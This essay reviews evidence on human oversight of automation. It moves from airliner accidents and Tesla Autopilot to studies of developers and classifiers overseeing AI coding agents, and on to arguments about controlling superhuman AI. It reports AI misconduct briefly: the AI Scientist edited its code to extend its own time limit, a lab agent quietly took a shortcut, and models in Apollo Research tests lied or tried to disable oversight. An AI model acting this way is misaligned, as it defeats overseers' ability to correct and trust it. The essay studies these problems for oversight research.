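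The aircraft's monitoring system responds to each fault with a checklist, and the captain, Richard de Crespigny, estimated that the crew faced more than 120 checklists. Some were wrong because the debris had destroyed sensors as well as the things they measured, so the fuel and hydraulic systems produced instructions based on false readings. In a reply to a reader in *QF32 Book*, de Crespigny (2012) explained that the crew guarded against these instructions by never acting on a single indication. Before following a checklist, they looked for signs of the same fault in related systems.

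The captain also shifted the crew's attention from what had failed to what still worked. Flight Safety Australia's *The lessons of history* traces the idea to Gene Kranz, the NASA flight director who told his team to do the same during the Apollo 13 emergency. De Crespigny described building "basically a Cessna" from what remained: wings, enough engines and fuel, electrical power and brakes. The crew could leave mostly unexplained how the hundreds of failures affected one another, as long as they had a reliable list of what they needed to land.

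This comparison is limited evidence for the Qantas 32 crew's method, because the flights differed in other ways. Qantas 32 had five pilots in the cockpit, and the aircraft stayed controllable while they spent about 50 minutes on the checklists. Air France 447 had two pilots in the cockpit and left its safe range of speeds and angles in under a minute. Most of the explanation for Qantas 32's success also comes from the captain's own later accounts, and nobody can rerun the flight with a crew that used the ordinary method. Still, the method addresses what was missing on the other flights. De Crespigny's crew checked whether the instruments agreed before acting on any of them, while Air France's pilots seem to have followed a flight director that the unreliable-airspeed procedure required them to switch off.

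### Leveson's process models

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has built a general theory of accidents around this kind of mismatch. She treats safety as a control problem. Every controller, human or automatic, has a goal, a way to act on some process, feedback about that process, and a process model, which is its picture of how the process works and what state it is in. The controller uses the model to choose an action, the action changes the process, and feedback updates the model. Thomas (2018), who works on the same methods, draws this loop in a set of slides and labels the process model "beliefs".

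Accidents often occur when a controller's model of a process does not match the process. The controller may then fail to take a necessary action, take a harmful one, act too early or too late, or continue an action for too short or too long a time. The Air France crew never took the action that would have ended the stall, and the Asiana crew kept the thrust at idle for too long. MCAS is also a controller. Its process model included a false angle of attack from one broken sensor, and it did what its designers intended for an aircraft at that angle.

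Leveson takes from Ashby the requirement that a controller have a model of the process it controls, but she does not require the model to be complete. A thermostat's model may contain one or two variables, while an air traffic controller needs a far more complicated one. The model must include the variables that determine which action is safe, and feedback must keep them up to date.

The theory is more distinctive when applied to the organisations above the cockpit. An airline controls its pilots through training and procedures, a manufacturer controls hazards through design, and a regulator controls both through rules and inspections. Each needs a model of the level below and feedback from it. Before the Air France crash, Airbus and the airline knew that Pitot probes could ice up and had decided to replace them. Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight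 447 took off. The European regulator had studied the icing events and decided not to make the replacement compulsory. All three were relying on crews to recognise a loss of airspeed readings quickly and apply the procedure. Other crews had repeatedly failed to apply it, but according to the BEA, the industry's reporting channels did not reveal this pattern.

The French regulator had little chance of finding weaknesses in Air France's crews through its inspections. It carried out about 80 a year at the airline, which made about 350,000 flights, or roughly one inspection for every 4,400 flights. A small airline with five long-haul aircraft got about one for every 1,000 flights. Crews knew what inspectors expected and usually behaved accordingly. The inspectors had sent Air France no specific comments about its crews, but the airline's internal review found that some of its long-haul pilots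 flew poorly and that some crews misjudged system failures.

Air traffic controllers also lacked feedback. Radio contact over the Atlantic was so unreliable that they treated silence as normal. About six hours passed between the time the crew should have reported and the first emergency message. Faster action would probably have saved nobody on this flight, but the delay shows how a controller can keep a false picture of a situation because no feedback arrives to correct it.

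In the 737 MAX accidents, the mistaken model was largely Boeing's model of its pilots. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in 2020, adds that pressure to compete with Airbus led Boeing to cut costs and protect the schedule. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, so the FAA looked at it less closely. Boeing also withheld MCAS's existence from pilots and kept delivering aircraft after it knew that an alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most of them. Endsley, who had studied takeovers with Kiris, told the same committee about shortcomings in the design of the pilots' displays and the safety culture behind it. Here one controller, Boeing, actively prevented others from correcting their models, a problem that better pilot training could not have fixed.

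These cases are considerable evidence that running a machine safely requires understanding its wider context. Somebody had to know how icing affects the probes, what crews do when several alarms go off together, and what happened on the previous flight. But the pilots did not need to know all of it. The Lion Air crew needed one line in a maintenance log, and the Air France crew needed practice at a procedure. The organisation as a whole has to understand the context and get the relevant part to whoever makes the decision.

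It is also hard to imagine a crash that would count against Leveson's theory, because after almost any accident, investigators can find someone whose beliefs were wrong in some respect. Sarter and Woods found in the simulator that false beliefs are also common on flights that end safely. The theory is useful for finding safeguards that depend on somebody's assumption, but it does not show how often such assumptions lead to disaster.

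### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airbus publishes fatal accident rates for four generations of airliners over their service lives. The first generation, the early jets of the 1950s and 1960s, had several fatal accidents per million flights. The second had more automatic systems and a rate somewhat under one per million. The third introduced electronic displays and the flight management computer, and has had roughly 0.2 per million. The fourth added computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and angle, and has had about 0.1 per million or fewer.

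A passenger on a fourth-generation aircraft is therefore dozens of times less likely to die in a crash than one on an early jet. Any harm automation has done to pilots' attention and skill has been far from enough to cancel out this gain in safety. This is the most important context for the accidents, two of which (Air France 447 and Asiana 214) involved fourth-generation aircraft.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement comes from automation. The case is strongest for two kinds of accident. Crews have flown intact aircraft into the ground far less often since displays began to show terrain and position, and they have lost control less often in aircraft whose computers resist a stall. But a terrain warning only gives the pilot information and, unlike an autopilot, does not fly the aircraft. Engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training also improved over the same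 decades. Newer aircraft tend to belong to richer airlines, and old ones often end up where maintenance and airports are worse. Airbus also has a commercial interest in comparing aircraft generations, because it makes many of the fourth-generation aircraft and Boeing's 737s belong to the third.

The rates also describe pilots and automation working together, so they don't show how safe either would be alone or how well pilots perform after the automation fails.

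### What US officials found about pilots

Accident reports leave out the failures that crews handled well. In 2013, a working group of US officials, airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions tried to fill this gap by studying how crews manage an aircraft's flight path. It used accident and incident reports together with observers' records of thousands of normal flights.

The group found that pilots regularly deal with equipment faults and other threats, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. This is evidence that human backup often works, and it could not have come from accident reports alone. The group also found recurring weaknesses in manual flying, knowing which mode the automation was in, and using the flight management computer. Pilots sometimes relied too heavily on automation and were reluctant to intervene. Gan and Gan note that the group recommended giving pilots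 opportunities to practise manual flight.

Three years later, the Transportation Department's Inspector General examined what the FAA had done about such skills. The agency had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation could still fly by hand, and it had limited means of finding out how often they did. It therefore could not tell whether airlines had followed its 2013 advice on manual flying. In Leveson's terms, the FAA was sending instructions to a process and getting very little feedback from it. The agency would have had trouble noticing if pilots' skills were poor, though the finding does not show that they were.

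### Supervised driving

Cars are a harder test of human backup than airliners because drivers have no copilot and almost no special training, and may have only a few seconds to respond to a hazard. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and analysed 467 of them in detail. In 211, the car ran into a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. The agency could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 cases, and in 59 of these the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and seemed to involve foreseeable misuse by the driver.

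The agency's explanation is close to Leveson's. Autopilot could be used in many situations and did little to keep drivers engaged, which left what the agency called a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. The Volvo test drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle showed the same gap, so attention warnings alone are unlikely to close it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings through a software update. The agency later opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because crashes had continued.

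In October 2025, the agency began investigating Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires supervision. The investigation covered about 2.9 million cars and followed 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights or driving into the wrong lane. The reports included 14 crashes. Among other things, the agency examined whether drivers had any warning or enough time to intervene. This is the second of Manheim and Homewood's conditions for active oversight, and it may not be met when a car runs a red light, even if the driver is watching closely.

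These counts are not crash rates, because the investigations did not establish how many miles drivers had covered safely. They also leave out many crashes, because Tesla automatically learns of a crash mainly when an airbag or similar device goes off, which happens in only about 18 percent of the crashes that police record.

Tesla's own figures have the opposite problem. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it. At least part of this more than sixfold difference arises because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. Suppose that, with or without Autopilot, a car crashes once per 4 million miles on motorways and once per 800,000 miles elsewhere. If 90 percent of assisted miles and 30 percent of unassisted miles are on motorways, the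 assisted cars will average one crash per 2.9 million miles and the others one per 1.1 million. Autopilot would then appear to cut crashes per mile by almost two-thirds even though it had no effect.

In 2024, insurance researchers in the United States compared BMW and Nissan cars with and without partial automation. They found little convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision is close and doesn't require the driver to supervise it, has a much better record. This suggests that how work is divided between a person and a system matters at least as much as how much of it the system does.

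### Selection bias and averages

Accident reports over-represent failures. Several crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way as Air France 447, and many of them also doubted the stall warning, but they kept control and few people have heard of them. The Lion Air crew that used the cutout switches would be just as obscure if the aircraft had not crashed the next day. An investigator who reads only about crashes will tend to overestimate how dangerous a misunderstanding usually is. Accident reports also leave out cases where automation prevented an accident, for example by keeping an aircraft out of a stall.

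A low accident rate doesn't show that misunderstandings are rare, either. Suppose pilots seriously misread their automation on one flight in 1,000, and one in 10,000 of those flights ends in a fatal crash. There would then be one fatal crash per ten million flights, about the rate for the newest generation of airliners. The record would look excellent even though pilots were misreading their automation many times a day around the world. Only observations of ordinary flights, like those the 2013 working group used, can separate how often pilots misread the automation from how often a misreading ends in a crash.

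Averages can also hide the danger of a new aircraft model. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in its first two years, a rate of roughly three or four per million flights, which is closer to the rate for early jets than for the 737s it replaced. Older 737s made so many flights over the same period that the rate for the whole family barely changed. Because the aircraft had changed, part of the pilots' experience and part of the safety record were poor guides to what would happen next. Boeing and the FAA had the first crash as a warning, but the aircraft kept flying for more than four months, until the second crash.

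## Studies of people overseeing AI agents at work

Investigators have decades of records on pilots, but research on people who oversee AI agents is only a few years old. Most of it concerns programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

### What an overseer sees and does

When a programmer asks an agent to add a password-reset page to a website, the agent may first write a plan for the programmer to approve. It then reads files, edits code and runs commands. Depending on its settings, it may stop to ask permission for some of these actions. A log records each step, often with the agent's comments. At the end, the programmer gets a summary and a "diff", which shows every changed line.

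In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh point out that people who use agents delegate judgement as well as action. A pilot tells an autopilot which heading to hold, but an agent given a goal works out the steps itself. The agent can make mistakes both in planning those steps and in carrying them out.

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components: knowledge of what the system can do and where it fails, observation of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and intervention in time to prevent harm. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. In the systems they examined, builders concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

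A complete log of what AI agents did can be too long to be useful for checking their work. In one study, researchers asked Magentic-One, a group of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, so anyone checking their steps had to read 7,230 words. Checking the answer with a list of birthplaces and a map would probably have been quicker.

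### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a fruit fly laboratory

An agent's answer is sometimes not enough to judge its work. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The team runs the agents and examines their results and logs afterwards instead of watching continuously, so the fieldwork is better evidence about auditing than about live monitoring.

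In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's answer was within the permitted margin of error, so a check of the answer alone would have passed it. But the team found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the group, and its speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

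Suppose the light makes three flies faster by 2, 4 and 6 millimetres per second. The average increase is 4, so an agent that looks only at the second fly gets the right answer. If the increases in the next batch are 2, 4 and 12, the average is 6, but the shortcut still gives 4. The researchers needed to know how to analyse fly data and what the agent had done with it, but not why the language model had chosen that fly. This is only one case, but it supports the claim that an overseer must understand the task and its context, a claim that experiments have hardly tested.

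Monitoring means following the work while there is still time to intervene. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, showed how a simple graph could help people monitor an agent that had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if their lines on the graph don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A person can see this at a glance, without reading logs.

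The graph can't reveal every error, though. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between the two programming languages can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the lines in the graph still alternate. Passi and Singh recommend that builders show overseers a few useful cues instead of everything the agent does. This suits people's limited attention, but each cue exposes only certain kinds of error, and somebody has to know beforehand which cues matter.

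People steer the agent before it starts, by setting its limits and giving it instructions. The laboratory's team disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. Short instructions left the agent to choose a method, which made its mistaken assumptions easier to see. Long ones gave it steps and helper code, and the project's supervisor worried that they could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small trial, the agent did a little worse with short instructions but cost more to run with long ones. Outside a test, it doesn't matter if the instructions contain most of the solution, unless writing them takes as long as doing the job.

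A limit that an agent can't change is more dependable than an instruction. In 2024 Sakana AI tested an automated research system called the AI Scientist. When its experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It could not have extended a limit set outside the files it could edit.

### Shortcuts that programmers take

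For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and 16 used agents at work several times a week.

Much of the developers' oversight happened before the agent wrote any code. They listed things it must never delete, agreed plans with it and split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched it work, partly because these smaller tasks finished quickly and they could then look at the result. One developer who intervened midway found that corrections didn't get the agent back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

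Reviewing finished code came up most often in the interviews. It was hard because the developers had not written the code. One spent "quite a bit of time" understanding a program to make a change as small as a font size. After each correction, developers felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have altered something else.

To save time, many of the people studied treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. A plan is much shorter than the code, and a reader can sometimes see from it that the agent has misunderstood the request. But it describes what the agent intends to do, so the reader can't tell from it whether the agent later did something different.

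Others accepted code if it passed its tests. This is a better shortcut, since a test runs the code and doesn't rely on the agent's description of it. One developer thought nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the customer wanted. Overseeing the agent would then be like reading a formal statement and leaving the proof to a checker. But ordinary tests try only some of the possible inputs, and if the agent wrote them, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

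Developers also skimmed summaries, explanations and code for anything odd, and they tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature written in the programming language Go after learning the language for less than a month, having reviewed every line and thought "they looked legit". Another gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but two agents that learned from similar material may make the same mistake. Trusting an agent on unfamiliar subjects is probably the most dangerous of these shortcuts, because the overseer is least likely to notice the agent's mistakes there.

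Not all the developers took shortcuts. One approved every line of serious software because colleagues would rely on someone knowing exactly how it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The interviews are good evidence that experienced people use these shortcuts, but they can't show how many errors get through because of them. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and longer ones may be harder to oversee.

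### How often people approve and interrupt agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses usage records, which cover far more people than interviews do, to describe how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share had risen to more than 40 percent.

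Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching for trouble and stepping in. That is plausible, because the most common reason for interrupting, accounting for 32 percent of interruptions, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. But the records include only problems that people noticed, and people who complete 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

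On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These questions help an overseer when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong.

When other customers used Anthropic's models in their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons.

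Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a much less favourable picture of human approval. Users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of plans. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Users may reject plans more often because they can compare a plan with what they want, whereas judging a command requires knowing what it will do. Some users may also have rejected a plan because they had thought of a better one.

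An experiment gives stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The researchers also gave the same commands to a classifier, an automatic check that decides whether to allow an action. The testers blocked 143 commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

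| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would therefore have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers had no project at stake, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose company could lose its database. But their performance fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The stakes were just as low at the start, so the decline suggests fatigue or habit. Anthropic published the results in support of a change to its own product.

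By June 2026, 62 percent of users had weakened manual approval, either by switching off the permission checks at some point or by telling the agent not to ask again about certain commands. Some had allowed it to run any Python code, which is almost the same as allowing every command because a Python program can do nearly anything.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for most individual and team plans. In this "auto mode", the agent returns to asking a person after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The person is then much like a pilot whose autopilot has disconnected, except that an agent can usually wait while the person reads the log.

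### More work than people can read

AI now produces far more work than people could check line by line. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), which reports on the company's filing for a stock market listing. The filing doesn't define a "contribution" or make clear how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's engineers spend more time directing and reviewing AI-generated work.

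From July to September, the average amount of code per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 average. An engineer who needed half an hour to read a day's code in 2024 would now need more than 22 hours.

The agents produce more than code. About 30,000 of them were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Soni's Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. They made more than a billion decisions that month. The company had 5,300 staff at the end of September, according to Infobae. If all of them had spent 160 hours in August only reviewing decisions, they would have had about three seconds for each one.

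Anthropic screens every action automatically, and the screening blocked about one decision in 47,000. That came to more than 21,000 blocked decisions in a month, which a team of people could study. They would also need to examine a sample of the allowed actions to look for anything the screening missed.

People can stay involved even when AI writes most of the code. Google's chief executive said that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). At Google DeepMind, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). That figure doesn't measure how closely people check the code, since someone who redirects an agent halfway through a job may never read everything it produces.

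A careful reviewer would still find plenty to correct in AI models' work. The research group Epoch AI gives models realistic tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round with six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in that round averaged 65 percent of the available marks.

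*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Nearly finished work can be harder to review than obviously bad work, because the reviewer has to find a few faults in work that is mostly right. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to leave all the reviewing to them.

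According to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic states in its filing that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of its most advanced models autonomously without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

### Whether agents make their overseers worse

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies design agents damages the oversight those agents need. Samir Passi co-wrote this paper, the developer interview study and the laboratory study, so the three are not independent evidence.

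The argument starts with the overseer's workload. One person has to use the agent, approve its actions, judge whether they are safe and foresee their consequences. The information arrives faster than anyone can read it. People get tired and start approving requests without much thought, and they lose skills through lack of practice.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. Suppose a tired overseer approves a confident summary without checking it. If the approval counts as success in training, the system will produce more summaries of that kind, and overseers will check even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval that is no longer good evidence that the work is right.

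The paper collects considerable evidence that people rely too much on automation and that unused skills fade. Anthropic's experiment adds direct evidence that people get worse at checking an agent's requests over the course of a session. But Mitchell and colleagues infer the long-term effect on people overseeing agents mainly from research on other technology and from self-reports. They present the feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure it. The loop would be weaker where developers also reward agents for results that don't depend on human approval, such as code that passes reliable tests.

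Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is also some evidence that oversight doesn't simply decline with use, but it doesn't show how many errors those users miss. A direct test would be to randomly assign developers to work with or without agents for several months, then compare how many planted errors each group finds.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and the workplace. Overseers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and could review related actions together instead of one request at a time. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the work, and stop rewarding people for volume alone.

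Some proposals involve monitoring the overseer. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, the reviewer may have stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving a file open before approving it. They also cite early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance. Most remedies come from research on other systems, so it is uncertain how well they would work with agents.

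One of the three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents take actions, while search engines return results for a person to judge, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The difference is real, but Anthropic's usage data suggest that people do adapt how they supervise agents, though not necessarily well enough.

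Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. According to the paper, this is partly true, but explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and no display can fix a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of expertise. This reply is convincing, and the apartment-price experiment supports it.

The last objection is that AI systems will become aligned well enough with human aims to need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences relies on the same human judgement they expect to get worse. Developers can replace human ratings with ratings from other AI models. Training would then no longer depend on tired raters, but people would lose a way to correct the system.

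### What EU law will require an overseer to understand

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that employers use to choose job applicants and banks use to assess borrowers. An agent that writes ordinary business software would generally fall outside this category. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

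- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisations must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

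These duties have not started yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

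The Act therefore requires an overseer to have some model of the system but not a complete one. The word "relevant" does not specify how much the overseer must know, which will depend on the system and its use. The Act does not separately require the overseer to understand the wider context, though a recruiter could hardly interpret a job applicant's score without knowing what the job involves.

It is harder to tell whether an overseer who meets these conditions will catch anything. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision. An overseer could be trained on overreliance and have a working stop button, yet still approve most dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of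 harm. They also recommend that organisations look for patterns over days or weeks, as well as checking individual outputs, and correct the system or the way people use it. This slower review doesn't require anyone to keep up with an agent in real time, but it can only prevent future harm.

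## Arguments from pilots, executives and other people in charge

People already direct others whose work they cannot follow. Patients agree to operations they could not perform, executives approve plans drawn up by engineers and lawyers, and passengers choose a destination without knowing how to fly. Some writers on AI take these cases as evidence that people could stay in charge of machines far more capable than themselves. Others make a less hopeful comparison, to a child who has inherited a company.

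A comparison like this is evidence only if the two cases share whatever makes the familiar one work. Whales are shaped like fish and live in the same water, but they don't have gills. To learn about AI from surgery, we need to know why patients are usually safe with surgeons they don't understand, and whether the same reason would apply to an AI system.

### Supervising agents like employees

The journalist Timothy Lee, in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025), thinks organisations can avoid cutting back on human checking of AI decisions, because they have always had to delegate work to people who might pursue their own interests. He was answering a 2024 warning from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors that competition might force companies, governments and armies to make such cuts.

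Lee doubts that people can oversee an agent well by approving its actions one by one. While testing a coding agent, Lee often didn't understand the commands it wanted to run, and eventually gave it blanket permission for many of them. Lee thinks least privilege, which means giving each worker access only to what the job requires, is more promising. Companies can't apply it very strictly to employees, because they do many different things in a week. With AI agents, companies can create a separate copy for each task, put it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with only the files it needs, and delete the copy if they don't like the result.

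Lee also wants organisations to keep separating proposals from actions. An AI might one day draw a perfect factory blueprint in five minutes, but construction would still take months or years. If it takes two years, a month of review adds only about 4 percent to the total. During that month, the chief executive may realise she forgot to mention an important requirement, or a contractor may bring up something from a private conversation that nobody told the AI about. Lee concludes that review will stay worthwhile however intelligent the designer is, because good decisions also depend on "context and values".

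This is a good argument, and it doesn't require the reviewers to understand the AI or draw a blueprint of it. But it works best where acting takes much longer than deciding. A bodyguard can't wait for a review, and an army may feel it can't either if its enemy lets machines decide. In a reply to readers, Lee accepted that armies will leave some tactical decisions to drones, but expected commanders to keep deciding how many to send and where. Pilots divide the work with an autopilot in much the same way.

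Lee also sees dishonest AI as a familiar problem. The research group Apollo Research found that several models would lie to users or try to disable oversight when researchers gave them conflicting goals. Lee replies that people in authority also act in their own interests, and that organisations have ways to limit the damage. One reader objected that sandboxes and human approval don't protect against an AI that can break out of the sandbox or talk people into approving its actions. Lee gives no real answer to this in the essay, because Lee doesn't expect superintelligence.

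### Alice and her far more capable assistant

*What Success Might Look Like*, a post on the blog Working Through AI, assumes superintelligence. Its main character, Alice, runs a company whose AI, SuperMind, does research that she can't understand. Each morning a copy of SuperMind called Bob explains what the company is doing and what she has to decide. One of its projects is a huge data centre under a mountain range. The equipment is nothing like that of 2025, but Alice knows what the data centre is for and can ask how it will affect people.

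The post illustrates the danger with a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The clients fail because they dictate details they don't understand instead of explaining what they want to achieve. Alice avoids this by sticking to results she can recognise, just as a shopper who couldn't build a washing machine can still tell when the clothes come out dirty. When she can't judge a result, Bob has to help her break the problem into parts she can judge.

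Alice has other protections. AIs from a different company check Bob's work and question Bob about its purpose. A human liaison officer, Charlie, talks to Bob every morning, although according to the post he could never catch an AI that intended to deceive him. Other people review the AIs' actions much later, so an AI can't succeed just by pleasing whoever is in front of it. A few defective AIs must be too weak to bring down the whole system.

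The story assumes that researchers have already solved the technical problem of making AI systems follow human instructions, so it is no evidence that they can, and the post doesn't present it as such. It makes a more persuasive case for the narrower claim that Alice can direct an AI without knowing how it works, if the AI welcomes correction. But nearly everything she knows about her company comes from Bob or other AIs. If they mislead her, staying at a level she understands won't help, because even sensible decisions will be based on false information.

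### What patients and executives rely on

A passenger doesn't need to know anything about flying, mostly because of other people. The pilot is on the same aircraft and also wants to land safely, a second pilot can take over, an authority licenses both, and investigators will study the flight recorders if something goes wrong. A patient can ask another surgeon for a second opinion, and a surgeon who operates carelessly may lose the right to practise. Executives have auditors who understand accounts as well as the finance department does. A dishonest expert in any of these jobs has to fool people who know the subject and are about as clever.

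These protections don't automatically extend to AI. An agent running on a server is in no danger if the aircraft it controls crashes. A court can fine the company that operates the agent, but it is unclear what punishment would deter the agent itself. If the agent is far more capable than any person, a second opinion has to come from another AI, which may have the same faults if its developers trained it in a similar way. On the other hand, a company can run copies of an agent through the same test a thousand times and record every action, which a hospital can't do with a surgeon.

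AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes a worrying comparison from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it until he grows up. Interviews, trial work and references won't help him much, because an applicant who plans to rob him can do as well in them as an honest one.

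The child in Cotra's comparison is in trouble mainly because he can't check the applicants and has nobody to do it for him. His ignorance of business matters less, since many adult heirs share it. A court and an honest trustee would make him much safer even if he learned nothing. Cotra's comparison and the one with executives therefore differ mainly on whether anyone trustworthy and capable enough will be available to check the AI.

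Mikhail Samin, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, responded to an essay which argued that AI would be easy to control, partly because each generation of controllable AIs can help people control the next. Samin also expects people to succeed with systems less capable than themselves, but expects them to fail with more capable ones. Both sides predicted success with the weaker systems, so that success can't settle the disagreement. Samin asks for a positive argument that a weaker system can control a much stronger one.

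For some tasks, there is such an argument. A proof checker is far less capable than the AI whose proof it checks, but it works for reasons that don't depend on the size of the gap. Outside such tasks the evidence is thinner, and overseers in Engels and colleagues' games generally did worse as the gap widened. When a reader placed the whole burden of proof on optimists, however, Samin disagreed, because no earlier technology has wiped out humanity and the claim that AI will do so needs good reasons too.

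### What an autopilot does not do

AI Impacts lists the counterargument that people already own software that does its task far better than they can, and don't seem to lose power because of it. That is true of route planners, for example, but neither a route planner nor an autopilot does anything to influence whether its owner replaces it.

An autopilot and an AI agent both have targets, but only the agent searches for new ways to reach its target, and it may choose one that nobody thought to forbid. For example, the AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit.

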